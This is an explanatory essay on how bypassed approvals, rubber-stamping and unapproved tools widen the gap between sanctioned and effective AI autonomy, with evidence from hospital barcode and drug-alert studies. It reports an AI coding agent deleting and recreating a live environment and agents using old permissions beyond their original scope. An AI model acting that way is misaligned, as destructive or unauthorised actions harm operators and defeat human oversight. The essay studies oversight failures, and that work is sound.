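# How staff workarounds and unapproved tools give AI more autonomy than oversight rules allow

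## Oversight tiers, workarounds and unapproved tools

Organisations that use artificial intelligence (AI) usually set rules on how closely people must supervise it. Many sort these rules into oversight tiers, which specify the AI tools or actions staff may use and how much human approval or monitoring each one needs. A low tier might let a tool summarise documents unchecked, while a high tier might require a manager's signature before the tool changes a customer's account. Some laws, including the European Union's AI Act, require human oversight of high-risk systems. Some staff skip the approval step, approve actions without reviewing them, or use tools their employer never assessed.

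In mid-December 2025, engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing division, let an AI coding tool called Kiro make changes to one of its systems. Four people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times, as summarised by GeekWire, that the tool chose to "delete and recreate the environment" and that a 13-hour interruption followed. Kiro is an AI agent, a system that takes actions such as running commands or sending messages. By default it asks for authorisation before acting, but a senior AWS employee told the newspaper that the engineers had let it resolve the problem without human intervention.

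Amazon disputes this, blaming a misconfigured role and writing that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool. A spokesperson told The Stack that the engineer's role had "broader permissions than expected". The two sides disagree about blame and about whether anyone chose to bypass anything. They differ much less on the gap between the rule and what happened. By default, a person authorises the tool's actions, but that day the tool had more freedom than anyone at Amazon says it should have had. Oversight tiers may therefore describe the intended level of autonomy rather than the actual one.

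### What a tier fixes

A tier sets which tool people may use, what the tool may do, and how closely someone has to watch it, and these can vary independently. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) distinguish an agent's agency, which depends on the tools it can use, from its autonomy, which they define as how far its developers design it to operate without the user's involvement. An agent that can only use a calculator but runs all day in the background has low agency and high autonomy. One that has many tools but keeps stopping to ask for feedback has high agency and low autonomy.

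Their scale of autonomy has five levels, each named after the user's role. To show that the level is a design choice, they give the agent the same model, tools, computer and request at every level. The request is to explain the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since ChatGPT's release.

| Level | User's role | What the agent does with the request | Control left to the user |
|---|---|---|---|
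| 1 | Operator | Suggests searches and summarises pages while the user plans and runs the research | Complete; the agent acts only when the user calls on it or approves a suggestion |
| 2 | Collaborator | Drafts a plan and shares the work | The user edits the plan and can take over the agent's work at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | Plans and carries out the research, asking for preferences and expertise | The user comments, pauses the agent and requests changes, but may have no way to take over directly |
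| 4 | Approver | Works alone until it meets an obstacle, needs a password or reaches an action that requires sign-off | The user answers those requests |
| 5 | Observer | Plans, researches, writes and revises alone | Activity logs and an emergency off-switch |

A scale like this becomes a tier system when someone attaches rules to its levels. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for classifying the agents that organisations build for themselves, adopts the five levels and calls for more rigorous governance at the higher ones. Engineering has older scales of this kind, including a ten-level scale for remote-controlled undersea work and the levels of driving automation for cars.

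Software often enforces the oversight rules for AI agents. A permission prompt asks the user to approve an action before the agent takes it. Some products offer grades of prompt: *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes an AWS product in which the user either confirms a proposed action or takes back control to change its details first. Prompts only protect users who pay attention to them. A sandbox, which is a closed environment that limits what an agent can reach, works even when no one is watching, but it needs more upkeep. Anthropic's engineering post about its coding agent, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, notes that each new capability needs its own configuration.

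Feng and colleagues define an agent's level by how its developers design it to operate, so the level is a property of the product. They propose that an independent body test agents and issue certificates that cap each one's level, with a renewal whenever its tools or surroundings change. Such a test would measure how much involvement the agent needs from a user, but not how much attention a particular user gives it at a given time. Feng and colleagues acknowledge this weakness, listing "meaningless rubber stamping" among the open problems at the approver level. They also note that if an approver-level agent can earn money after one simple approval, its risks are similar to those of an agent that does so alone. The approver level differs from the observer level mainly in what the approver does, so if the approver does nothing, the two levels are nearly the same.

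### Sanctioned and effective autonomy

Sanctioned autonomy is what the rules allow an AI system to do without a person checking, and effective autonomy is what the system actually does without that check. Drift is a gradual widening of the gap between them that nobody decided on.

Oversight in practice departs from the rules most simply when the required check never takes place. Many coding agents have a setting that approves every action in advance. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of trouble with agents and users' files, and found that user review had played a part in 105 of them. In 80, users had switched to automatic approval because the alternative was to answer hundreds of prompts in a session. These reports cannot show how often automatic approval ends badly, since people don't file reports when it goes well. A check can also lapse without the user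 changing a setting. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) describes permissions that stay in force after the conditions for them have changed. Of the 44 such incidents it counts, 28 involved agents using earlier access or authority for activities beyond its original scope, without anyone requesting or granting new permission.

In other cases the check takes place, but nobody examines what they are approving. Much of this comes from approval fatigue, the loss of attention caused by being asked to approve many mostly harmless actions, and automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the product's permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans it proposes. The 97% alone is weak evidence of inattention, because most prompts probably concern safe, routine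 commands. The contrast with plans is stronger evidence, although some of the difference must arise because judging a plan is different from judging a single command.

Careless users are only part of the problem. In 31 of the reports in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, the approval prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files, so even an attentive person could not have made an informed choice. A short instruction to run a script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever the script contains. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) state in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that having an overseer does not guarantee reliable oversight. They add that agents produce intermediate steps faster than people can meaningfully review them, so the problem grows as agents get better at long tasks.

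An override is a user's decision to proceed even though a safety system has objected or has not confirmed the step. It can be good oversight when the user exercises judgement, but the record may look the same when they do not. For example, a doctor might read a drug warning and order the drug anyway because she knows the patient has tolerated the combination for years, or she might dismiss the same warning unread.

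The remaining possibility is that the tool never entered the tier system. Long before chatbots, staff used software and devices for work without their organisation's approval, a practice known as shadow IT. Shadow AI is the same practice with AI tools. *Theory of Workarounds* (Alter, 2014) retells the case of an international hotel chain that capped email attachments at 2 or 4 megabytes and blocked common social networking features on its staff network. Hotel managers and marketing staff needed larger attachments and social networking to reach customers, so they quietly used mobile devices on the faster guest network. One manager paid personally for a private connection, with the immediate boss's tacit support.

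Shadow AI removes the organisation's oversight, but it does not by itself make the AI more autonomous. Suppose an employee pastes a draft letter into an unapproved chatbot, reads the reply line by line and rewrites half of it. Nobody at the company has assessed the vendor, confidential text may have left the company, and no log exists. Yet the employee is still an operator in Feng and colleagues' sense, and the chatbot's text is not used until a person has judged it. An approved agent, by contrast, may run all week on automatic approval. A survey that counts unapproved tools therefore measures lost organisational control. Measuring effective autonomy requires knowing what people did with the output and whether the tool could act on its own.

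### How much of the work anyone reviews

Skipped checks and empty checks compound each other, and a small calculation with invented figures shows how. Suppose a tier requires human approval for 100 of an agent's actions in a week. Saved permissions and shortcuts let 25 of them through with no prompt, so 75 reach the prompt. The user reads one in five of those and clicks through the rest. That makes 15 reviewed actions. In general:

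**reviewed share = share reaching the check × share of those examined**

Here, 0.75 × 0.20 = 0.15, so a person checked 15 of the 100 actions. The rules did not allow the agent to take any of these actions unchecked, but it took 85 that way. An auditor with only the approval log would find 75 approvals, each with someone's name on it, and could not tell that only 15 had been read.

If the organisation closes the gaps and forces all 100 actions through the prompt, the user reviews 20, assuming reading habits stay the same. Leaving the gaps open and getting the user to read 40% of requests would do better, at 30. But reading habits are unlikely to stay the same, because extra prompts wear people out. If closing the gaps cuts the reading rate from 20% to 12%, the user reviews 12 actions, fewer than before. For roughly this reason, Microsoft argued for sending only higher-impact or uncertain actions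 to a human reviewer, in a submission to a US government consultation that the *Singapore Consensus* cites. Under a rule that requires approval for the 30 riskiest actions, a user who reads two-thirds of the requests reviews 20. The rules then allow the other 70 to go ahead without review.

The formula is crude, which matters when interpreting real figures. It counts deleting a database and opening a text file as one action each. It also assumes that people who read a prompt understand the action, though some prompts are too uninformative for that. Finally, it leaves out actions in tools the organisation does not know about. If unapproved agents took 50 further actions that nobody reviewed, the reviewed share in the example would drop from 15% to 10%, but the organisation's own records would still give 15%.

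The formula's most serious omission instead makes it understate oversight, because approval in advance is only one form of supervision. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115, and found that they also set limits beforehand, follow the agent as it works and review the results afterwards. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* summarises a study of millions of interactions in which experienced users approved actions automatically more often than novices did, but also interrupted the agent more often. Watching an agent and stopping it when something looks odd is supervision, but the formula doesn't count it. A low reviewed share is a reason to check what other safeguards exist, but it doesn't show that there are none.

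### Why people bypass checks

Alter's theory treats bypassing a procedure as a decision. A workaround is an informal practice that departs from the prescribed procedure to get the work done. Alter's longer definition centres on an obstacle that people perceive as keeping them from a goal, either their own or the organisation's. Someone who perceives such an obstacle thinks of possible ways round it, depending on what they know, and weighs the benefits, costs and risks, including the risk that a monitoring system will notice. Ethical scruples may also influence the choice. The person then carries out one of these workarounds or decides against them all. Some consequences are local, and others affect people elsewhere.

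This sequence closely fits a programmer with a Friday deadline whose agent asks for approval forty times an hour. Switching the prompts off has an immediate and certain benefit, while the risk is vague and may fall on somebody else. Practitioners in Salerno and colleagues' study describe similar trade-offs, saying that how carefully they check depends on trust, time pressure, the importance of the task and the consequences of the action. Because these are self-reports, they are better evidence of what practitioners consider than of how carefully they check.

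Alter built the theory from more than 300 articles and adjusted it until it covered the examples in them. He acknowledges that he found no accounts of workarounds that people considered but never attempted. The theory can therefore explain a bypass after the fact, but it is little help in predicting when people will follow the rule. Ejnefjäll and Ågerfalk (2019), in *Conceptualizing Workarounds*, found that researchers have used the word "workaround" for different phenomena, which casts doubt on some of the literature's conclusions.

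Alter's definition excludes changes that come from inattention, accident or mistake, since nobody made them in pursuit of a goal. It includes pretending to comply, and he cites workers who repeatedly hit the return key to finish a compulsory training course. A tired user who approves a dangerous command without taking it in falls outside the definition, as does the engineer with the misconfigured role, if Amazon's account is right. The distinction matters for AI because penalties for bypassing might deter the workers in the training course but would not deter the tired user, who never decided to bypass anything.

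Alter sketches how a temporary fix can become routine, but two older lines of work explain this better. The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* recounts that she went looking for an organisation that had broken its rules, but found that NASA consistently followed a clear decision-making structure. Engineers knew about a problem with the rubber seals in the booster rockets. They kept applying fixes, the shuttle kept coming back, and NASA came to regard the problem as an acceptable risk. Before the last launch, engineers at the contractor advised against flying below 53°F. Their managers, under pressure from NASA, overruled them, and the temperature at liftoff was 36°F. Vaughan used the term "normalization of deviance" for this process, in which production pressure, poor communication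 and workplace culture make departures from a norm ordinary. Times Higher Education's *Risk in the rules* quotes a passage from her book in which engineers and managers together arrived at a view that let them "carry on as if nothing was wrong".

An agent that has run for a month on unread approvals without breaking anything is reassuring in the same way. Each uneventful week makes the next unread approval seem more reasonable, though the dangerous request may just not have come up yet. Vaughan's finding is also a warning to auditors, because staff can follow the formal procedure exactly while their standards slip.

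*Risk management in a dynamic society* (Rasmussen, 1997) explains where the pressure comes from. It describes work as bounded by economic failure, an unacceptable workload, and the limit of safe performance. Workers try to save effort, which moves behaviour away from the workload limit, while managers push for lower costs, which moves it away from economic failure. Together, these pressures move behaviour towards the limit of safe performance, in a "systematic migration" that no single person intends. Amazon's target of having 80% of staff use its AI coding tool every week, reported in Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*, may be a present-day example of such pressure, though this does not show that the target led anyone to skip a check.

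Good safety design keeps people from noticing the movement. Hazardous systems have several layers of defence, so when someone breaches one layer, nothing visible happens because the others hold. Rasmussen concluded that such defences tend to decay wherever cost pressure dominates. His main illustration is the capsizing of a ferry at Zeebrugge in 1987, where the people responsible for the vessel's design, the harbours, the cargo and the schedule had each made sensible local savings and none could see the combined effect. The same could happen with AI agents. A programmer might stop reading approval prompts because a colleague will review the finished code, while the colleague skims the code on the assumption that the programmer approved every step.

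Rasmussen was sceptical of the usual remedies. He argued that safety campaigns work only while somebody keeps up the pressure, and that people tend to use up any extra safety margin. He preferred to make the boundary of safe operation explicit and visible, and to let people practise working near it.

### When the workaround is the better rule

Much of the literature disputes the idea that the rules are right and the staff are the problem. Rasmussen wrote that in practice rules are "never followed to the letter", and pointed out that civil servants can stage a strike simply by obeying theirs. He judged that operators' violations, even in nuclear power plants, often looked quite rational given their workload and time constraints. *Theory of Workarounds* describes engineering analysts who knew from experience that their software gave wrong answers for pipes carrying hot fluids, so they entered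 the pipes as though they would run cold. A compliance check would have found false data, even though entering it produced the right answers.

*A Situational Perspective on Workarounds in IT-enabled business processes* (2014) traces the disagreement over workarounds to two research traditions. People who study compliance see workarounds as control failures, while people who redesign business processes see them as a source of improvement. Managers are also split, and *Why Managers Tolerate Workarounds* (2014) examines when they accept a workaround because it may improve performance.

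Which reading fits a given case depends on what the check was meant to prevent and whether anything else still prevents it. Switching off a prompt that appears every time an agent reads a file loses little if the agent runs in a sandbox with nothing sensitive inside. Switching off the prompt that appears before the agent deletes live data is much riskier. Workers feel the delay every time but, for the reason Rasmussen gave, almost never see the harm that a check averted. A worker's complaint that a check is useless is therefore strong evidence that it slows work down, but weak evidence about whether it prevents harm. The person who wrote the rule tends to see the harm but overlook the delay.

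It also matters whether the workaround stays hidden. Alter describes how a nurse's improvised shortcut on a bad shift can become a group's habit and later, once the organisation has learned from it, part of the official procedure or the software. That last step requires somebody to tell the people who write the rules. Staff who expect punishment have reason not to tell them, and then the written oversight tier stays the same while the practice changes.

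## Bypassed safety checks in hospitals: barcodes and drug alerts

Staff bypassing computerised checks has been measured best in hospitals. Since the early 2000s, researchers have accompanied nurses on drug rounds and counted the steps they skipped, while hospital software has logged how doctors respond to its warnings. The evidence on AI tools is newer, and more of it comes from surveys and the companies that sell the tools.

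Neither hospital check needs AI. A barcode scanner compares a drug and a patient with a doctor's order, and a drug warning comes from looking up two drugs in a database. In both, a person acts and the computer checks, the reverse of the roles with an AI agent. The hospital studies are therefore weak evidence of how well people judge an agent's actions. They are much better evidence of how people treat checks that interrupt them many times a day and are usually unnecessary, like the permission prompts a programmer gets from an agent.

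### How the barcode check should work

Giving a drug is the last step in a process that begins with the prescription, so if a nurse picks up the wrong one, no later step can catch the mistake. *Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems* (Koppel, Wetterneck and colleagues, 2008) cites an American estimate that the average hospital patient is subject to one error a day at this stage.

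Barcode systems guard against such errors by checking that the patient, drug, dose, route (by mouth or into a vein, for example) and time are right. Nurses scan their own badge, collect the drugs and compare each label with the patient's electronic medication record. They then scan the barcodes on the drug and the patient's wristband. If both match the order, they give the drug and record it. If something doesn't match, the system alerts the nurse, who either corrects the mistake or overrides the alert and enters a reason. Nurses can also override when a barcode won't scan. The system logs every alert, override and dose given.

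The Australian Commission on Safety and Quality in Health Care's *Scanning medication administration systems* (2021) concludes that scanning probably reduces errors, although much of the evidence is weak. Many studies only compared error rates before and after scanning was introduced, and most of the hospitals were introducing electronic medication records at the same time. One of these studies, *Effect of automated unit dose dispensing with barcode scanning*, found that errors fell from 19.5% to 15.8% of administrations and potentially harmful errors from 3.0% to 0.3%. The hospital introduced automated dispensing along with the scanners, so the whole improvement can't be attributed to scanning. But every potentially harmful error that remained involved a drug nobody had scanned.

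### What nurses did instead

Koppel and colleagues studied five American hospitals between 2003 and 2006. Staff don't readily discuss medication errors or departures from procedure, so the researchers combined five methods. They watched nurses at work, interviewed staff and managers, sat in on meetings about the scanners, took part in one hospital's formal analysis of how its drug process could fail, and examined a month of override logs from four of the hospitals. They found 15 types of workaround and sorted them into three groups.

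| Group | Types | Examples | Possible result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skipped steps | 7 | Giving a drug without scanning the drug or the patient; a second nurse confirming a high-risk drug without looking at it | Wrong patient, drug, dose, route or time |
| Steps out of order | 1 | Recording a drug as given before the patient has taken it | The record shows a dose the patient never took |
| Unauthorised steps | 7 | Scanning a copy of the patient's barcode kept somewhere other than on the patient; muting the alarm | Wrong patient, drug or dose |

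The researchers also identified 31 types of cause, and most workarounds had several. Many were mundane, such as patients chewing, soaking or removing their wristbands. Other patients were asleep or under sterile drapes, and nurses would have had to disturb them to follow the procedure. Missing or unreadable wristbands accounted for 3,631 of the 6,035 logged patient overrides for which the researchers could identify a cause.

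Some of the carts that held the computers were too big for patients' rooms. Others had to stay plugged into a socket in the corridor, partly because their batteries kept failing. Staff then charged the batteries continually, which made them fail sooner, and one hospital group eventually replaced the batteries in all its machines. When the cart was stuck outside, a nurse would carry the scanner to the bedside and leave the screen behind. If it was the wrong patient, the alarm appeared on the screen in the corridor, where the nurse couldn't see it.

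Other causes arose outside the ward. When a pharmacy sent two 20 mg tablets for a 40 mg order, the scanner might accept only the barcode of a 40 mg tablet. Some barcodes wouldn't scan because someone had covered them with a label reminding staff to scan. Koppel and colleagues found no malicious intent behind any of the workarounds and judged that design faults had caused many of them.

One cause was that some nurses trusted the scanner too much. They stopped reading the drug's name and dose because they expected the scanner to catch any mistake. The hospital had introduced it to supplement the nurses' own reading, but for these nurses it had become the only check. This is automation bias, and it is the part of the barcode case most like an AI system working with less supervision than the rules intend.

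In December 2005, nurses at the four East Coast hospitals overrode the system for 10.3% of the medications and 4.2% of the patients they charted. These figures cover both drugs recorded without a scan and mismatch alerts that nurses dismissed. The logs often don't show why nurses overrode the system. Of 31,772 medication overrides, 24,620 fall under a general heading for barcodes that wouldn't scan, which doesn't specify whether the problem was the barcode, the scanner or something else.

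The logs also omit some of the most worrying behaviour. If a nurse scans a copy of a wristband in the corridor, the scan triggers no override and the record shows a correctly identified patient. Koppel and colleagues warn against using override rates to measure how often workarounds happen. An auditor who relied on the log would be most reassured by wards where staff used workarounds that trigger no override.

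The same hospitals had good evidence that the check was worth having. In the year from June 2006, 23,828 alerts apparently led staff to switch to a different drug or patient instead of overriding them. That is about one useful alert for every 250 scans, so a nurse may go a whole shift without seeing one.

### Whether workarounds lead to errors

Koppel and colleagues listed the errors that each workaround could allow, but they didn't measure any. A Dutch team, van der Veen, van den Bemt and colleagues (2018), measured errors in 5,793 drug administrations to 1,230 patients and reported the results in *Association between workarounds and medication administration errors in bar-code-assisted medication administration*. Trained pharmacy students accompanied the nurses, who knew they were being observed but not exactly what the students were recording. Administrations with a workaround were more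 likely to include an error (adjusted odds ratio 3.06, 95% confidence interval 2.49 to 3.78).

The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, and an odds ratio compares the odds in two groups. If nurses made errors in 10% of administrations without a workaround, for example, the odds would be 0.10 ÷ 0.90, or about 0.11. An odds ratio of 3.06 would raise the odds to 0.34, a probability of about 25%. A starting rate of 30% would rise to about 57%, which is less than double. An odds ratio of three therefore means about three times as many errors only when errors are rare. "Adjusted" means the statistical model allowed for other differences the researchers had measured. The confidence interval lies well above 1, the value for no association, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

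Ruling out chance doesn't show that the workarounds caused the errors, though. A nurse with too many patients might skip the scan and separately forget a dose, and a drug missing from the cart could also lead to both. This is a particular concern because 78% of the errors were omissions, in which the patient didn't receive a drug at all. Scanning is better suited to catching drugs that nobody had ordered (8%) and wrong doses (6%). Workarounds seem likely to cause some errors, since a scanner can't catch a mistake when the barcode isn't scanned. It is much less clear how many of the extra errors would disappear if every nurse scanned every drug.

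The Dutch team's two papers report different rates of workarounds. The 2018 paper's conclusion gives 66% of administrations. Van der Veen, Taxis and colleagues (2020), in *Factors associated with workarounds in barcode‐assisted medication administration in hospitals*, analyse the same 5,793 administrations and report workarounds in 3,633 (62.7%), without explaining the earlier figure. The later figure is safer because it comes with a count, which matches the 2018 percentages for individual types of workaround. Those percentages are shares of the workarounds, so "not scanning at all", at 36%, happened in about 23% of all administrations.

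Even 62.7% is six times the override rate in the American logs. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the Dutch observers counted any departure from the ward's procedure, including ones that logs don't record, and the hospitals, software and decade also differed. Still, the size of the gap suggests that a study based only on logs will find a small fraction of what an observer on the ward would see.

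### When nurses skip the scan

Of the conditions examined in the 2020 paper, staffing had the strongest association with workarounds. When a ward had six or more patients per nurse, 85% of administrations involved a workaround, compared with 45% when it had five or fewer (adjusted odds ratio 5.61). Workarounds were also more likely during rounds between 6 p.m. and 10 p.m. than in the early morning (adjusted odds ratio 3.60), and less likely on Sundays than on Mondays, Wednesdays and Saturdays.

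Nurses' length of experience and the number of drugs each patient received made no significant difference. Extra training for new staff would therefore not address most of the problem. Van der Veen and colleagues suggest reducing nurses' workload, for example by giving pharmacy technicians sole responsibility for drug rounds, and call for trials to test whether that works.

The staffing result needs some caution because each hospital used different barcode software. The average number of patients per nurse ranged from four in one hospital to seven in another. If the hospital with the most patients per nurse also had the clumsiest software, the analysis could have attributed part of the software's effect to staffing. The researchers adjusted for differences between wards and between nurses, but with only four hospitals this reduces the problem without removing it.

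In *Barcode medication administration technology use in hospital practice*, Mulac, Mathiesen and colleagues (2021) followed 44 nurses on two wards of a 700-bed Norwegian hospital as they gave 884 medications to 213 patients. The nurses left 29% of the medications and 20% of the patients' wristbands unscanned. Only 78% of the medications had a barcode, and 196 of the 259 unscanned medications lacked one. Nurses scanned about nine in ten of the medications that had a barcode.

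Most of the missed scans therefore seem to be the fault of whoever was supposed to put barcodes on the drugs, though a manager who saw only the 71% scanning rate might blame the nurses. Nurses did choose not to scan in some cases. Several told the researchers that they didn't use the scanner every day, and nurses on busy wards tended to abandon it because they felt it slowed them down. Laptop batteries were low in 13% of observations, a problem the American hospitals had also had some fifteen years earlier. Nurses also ran back and forth to a distant medication room to fetch missing drugs. Still, scanning stopped nurses from giving wrongly dispensed drugs to 11 patients.

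These causes recur across countries. *Facilitators and Barriers Associated With the Use of Barcode Technologies* (Kuitunen, Laakkonen and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 11 qualitative studies from six countries, including the one by Koppel and colleagues. Eight of the studies described workarounds. Materials such as drug labels and wristbands, system design and the work environment appeared only as obstacles to scanning. The literature search dates from November 2022, so the review misses newer work. *I know I shouldn't but …*, a 2025 study of nurses, again describes computer carts left in the corridor, along with nurses who memorise patients' details instead of checking them at the bedside.

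The review also found that comparing wards or individual nurses by how often they scan was itself an obstacle, because staff resent being ranked on faults they can't fix. Other kinds of feedback may do better. In *Raising the barcode*, Grailey, Brazier and Franklin (2024) tested a feedback scheme designed with behavioural science on five wards. Scanning rose for the first six weeks, then levelled off for the remaining twelve. The gain didn't vanish, so this is a better result than Rasmussen's scepticism about safety campaigns would predict. Feedback can help when nurses skip a working barcode, but not when a drug has no barcode.

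### Why doctors override drug alerts

When a doctor orders a drug on a computer, the ordering system compares it with the drugs the patient already takes and warns of possible interactions. In most systems the doctor can dismiss the warning with a click, and doctors usually do. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* counted 38,409 "very severe" alerts at a large teaching hospital between 2019 and 2021 and found that doctors overrode 88.2% of them. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023) found that doctors at a Saudi hospital overrode 6,551 of 7,098 alerts (92%).

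Many alerts deserve to be overridden, so these figures don't prove carelessness. In *Drug interaction alerts in older primary care patients*, researchers judged only one alert in eleven to be medically worth acting on before the patient's next regular visit. At that rate, a doctor could override 91% of alerts without making a mistake. Pharmacists at the teaching hospital reviewed overrides and recommended a change in only 3.2% of them. Part of the problem there was that the software ignored patient data, such as heart tracings, that would have shown the drug combination to be safe.

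The reasons doctors enter for overriding alerts don't show how many of them considered the alert first. In the Saudi hospital, the most common reason was a promise to monitor the patient as recommended (33%), followed by a promise to adjust the dose (27.1%). Some doctors will have meant these promises, but others may have chosen them as the quickest way to close the window. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, published in January 2026, describes how false alerts make overriding a habit over time, so that doctors miss the alerts that could prevent harm. The Saudi hospital's counts also cover only decisions made inside its ordering system, so they don't record whether a doctor consulted an unapproved AI tool about the same prescription.

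### Ranking alerts by severity

If the problem is too many trivial alerts, one remedy is to treat the serious ones differently. *Tiering drug-drug interaction alerts by severity increases compliance rates* (Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues, 2009) compared two American teaching hospitals that used the same database of drug interactions. Only one ranked its alerts by severity and presented each rank differently. Over a year, the two hospitals generated 71,350 alerts. Doctors at the hospital with ranked alerts accepted 100% of the most severe ones, compared with 34% of equally severe alerts at the other hospital. For moderately severe alerts, they accepted 29%, compared with 10% at the other hospital.

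The 100% compliance with top-level alerts doesn't show that ranking made doctors think harder, because the system used a hard stop at that level and refused to process the order. The figure also rests on few cases. Patient Safety Solutions' *Overriding Alerts…Like Surfin’ the Web* (2009), a consultancy's column on the study, reports that the top level made up only 0.2% of alerts, which would be around 60 in the year. The moderate alerts are more informative because doctors could override them. However, the column notes that doctors at the first hospital had to take some action before continuing, while the other hospital's alerts didn't interrupt them at all. The comparison therefore tests ranking and interruption together, in two hospitals that may have differed in other ways.

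A hospital in Baltimore tried something closer to ranking alone. It stopped showing medium-severity interaction alerts and left the appearance of the severe ones unchanged, hoping doctors would pay more attention to the remaining alerts. *The Effect of Eliminating Intermediate Severity Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts* (2019) compares the five months before the change with the five months after. The share of orders that triggered an alert of any kind fell from 25.6% to 16.0%, but the share of alerts that doctors accepted rose only from 5.3% to 7.4%. When an interaction alert appeared by itself, doctors accepted 2.1% before the change and 3.9% afterwards. They accepted alerts about duplicate drugs at the same rate as before, and allergy alerts slightly less often.

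This fits poorly with a simple theory of approval fatigue, which predicts that people will read more carefully when there is less to read. Even the small gain may not reflect a change in behaviour. The earlier figure mixes medium and severe alerts, so if doctors had always taken severe ones a little more seriously, removing the medium ones would have raised the average by itself. Doctors were still seeing alerts on one order in six, which may be too many for anyone to start reading them again. They may also have kept a habit of skipping alerts that they formed when there were more of them. The hospital had also kept a poor display that showed several kinds of warning together in identical type, and only once the doctor was ready to sign.

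*Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has the largest recent dataset. It examined 123,914 prescriptions that a rule-based program flagged in 2024 at an eye, ear, nose and throat hospital in Shanghai. The hospital used three levels of flag, which differed in what the doctor had to do.

| Level | What the doctor had to do | Prescriptions flagged | Share not issued |
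|---|---|---|---|
| Reminder | Nothing; the alert was for information only | 52,146 | 1.0% |
| Warning | Revise the prescription or give a reason | 68,341 | 54.2% |
| Mandatory | Revise the prescription | 3,427 | 96.9% |

The differences between levels are large, though the levels also covered different mistakes. Doctors withdrew 68% of prescriptions flagged for dose or frequency, but only 1.7% of those flagged because the drug didn't suit the diagnosis. At almost any level, doctors will follow a rule they agree with. In April 2024, pharmacists rewrote the dosage rule for a children's nasal spray. Flags for the spray rose from a handful a month to 3,022 in May, and over the year doctors withdrew about 85% of the prescriptions the rule flagged. The share of all flagged prescriptions that doctors withdrew rose from 22% in March to 40% in May, then fell to 33% by December.

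### An alert that was almost impossible to skip

The cleanest evidence on forcing people to comply comes from a randomised trial at two hospitals affiliated with the University of Pennsylvania, published in 2010 and described in *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects* (Strom and Schinnar, 2011). The trial concerned warfarin, which prevents blood clots, and trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, a common antibiotic. Patients who take both are much more likely to bleed. Pharmacists already telephoned doctors who prescribed the pair, but some doctors went on prescribing it.

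The researchers randomly assigned nearly 2,000 clinicians, most of them junior doctors, to that existing practice or to a new alert that blocked the order. The alert labeled the combination "completely prohibited" except when the patient urgently needed the antibiotic. Clinicians could get past it only by calling the pharmacy or stating that the antibiotic was meant to prevent a particular type of pneumonia. They used the pneumonia exception seven times. Penn Medicine, the university's health system, calls the design a "nearly hard stop", meaning that clinicians can get past it only by a deliberately inconvenient route.

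Success meant that the clinician didn't order the drug again within ten minutes. This happened after 57% of the 194 alerts in the group with the new system, and in 13.5% of the 148 cases in the comparison group in which the alert would have appeared. The new alert therefore roughly halved the share who reordered, from 86.5% to 43%. Strom and Schinnar describe clinicians with the new alert as 88% less likely to reorder, but this figure is the reduction in the odds. The effect is large for a change to one window on a screen, and random assignment makes it hard to attribute to anything else. It was greatest in the first three months and then declined steadily, although the groups still differed at the end.

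The university's ethics board stopped the trial early because the alert had delayed treatment for four patients. One waited three days for the antibiotic, and another, who was critically ill, didn't receive it preventively when they should have. Two went without warfarin, one for a day and the other for three days. A review of their records found no infection or clot that the delays could have caused. The board had originally hesitated to approve the trial because it was so sure the alert would work that it thought withholding it from the comparison group might be unethical.

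It is unknown whether the alert did more good than harm. Strom and Schinnar note that nobody had examined how many patients bled after receiving both drugs, so the trial measured the harms of blocking but not its benefit to patients. The researchers found the four delays because they reviewed unintended effects every month. A hospital that installed the alert without studying it, which the ethics board first thought was the obvious choice, might have seen only the fourfold rise in the desired response.

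### Ranking, blocking and repairing

The drug alert studies suggest that a tier's label matters less than what the tier requires of people. Shanghai's reminders required no response and had almost no effect. Baltimore's severe alerts had a higher official ranking than the alerts the hospital had removed, but doctors could dismiss them in exactly the same way, and did so about 96% of the time. Behaviour changed much more when a tier required a response, such as a written reason or a revised prescription. An organisation that sorts actions into tiers but attaches the same dismissible prompt to each probably gains little from the sorting.

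A block is the most effective demand, but the Pennsylvania trial shows that it fits badly when some patients need both drugs. According to Penn Medicine, about 300 patients a year still received the pair after the hospitals went back to telephone calls from pharmacists, and in some cases, such as patients with HIV, this was justified. For a combination like that, the process for exceptions matters as much as the block. It has to make a doctor think without causing a patient to miss three days of treatment. Blocks are easier to defend for the 0.2% of alerts at the top of the ranking in Paterno and colleagues' study, if there is almost never a good reason to proceed.

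The Shanghai hospital's exception route shows how human review can weaken. A doctor who disagreed with a warning could give a reason, and if a pharmacist was online, the prescription went to that pharmacist. If the pharmacist didn't answer within 30 seconds, the system issued it. Only 1,384 of the flagged prescriptions, about 1%, went to pharmacists for review, and 295 of those timed out. When pharmacists did object, the doctor could still reject the objection and proceed. The warning level nominally had a human reviewer, but a prescription with a stated reason usually went through whether or not anyone had looked at it. A time limit like this prevents the delays that patients faced in Pennsylvania, but it also lets the system issue prescriptions that no pharmacist has checked.

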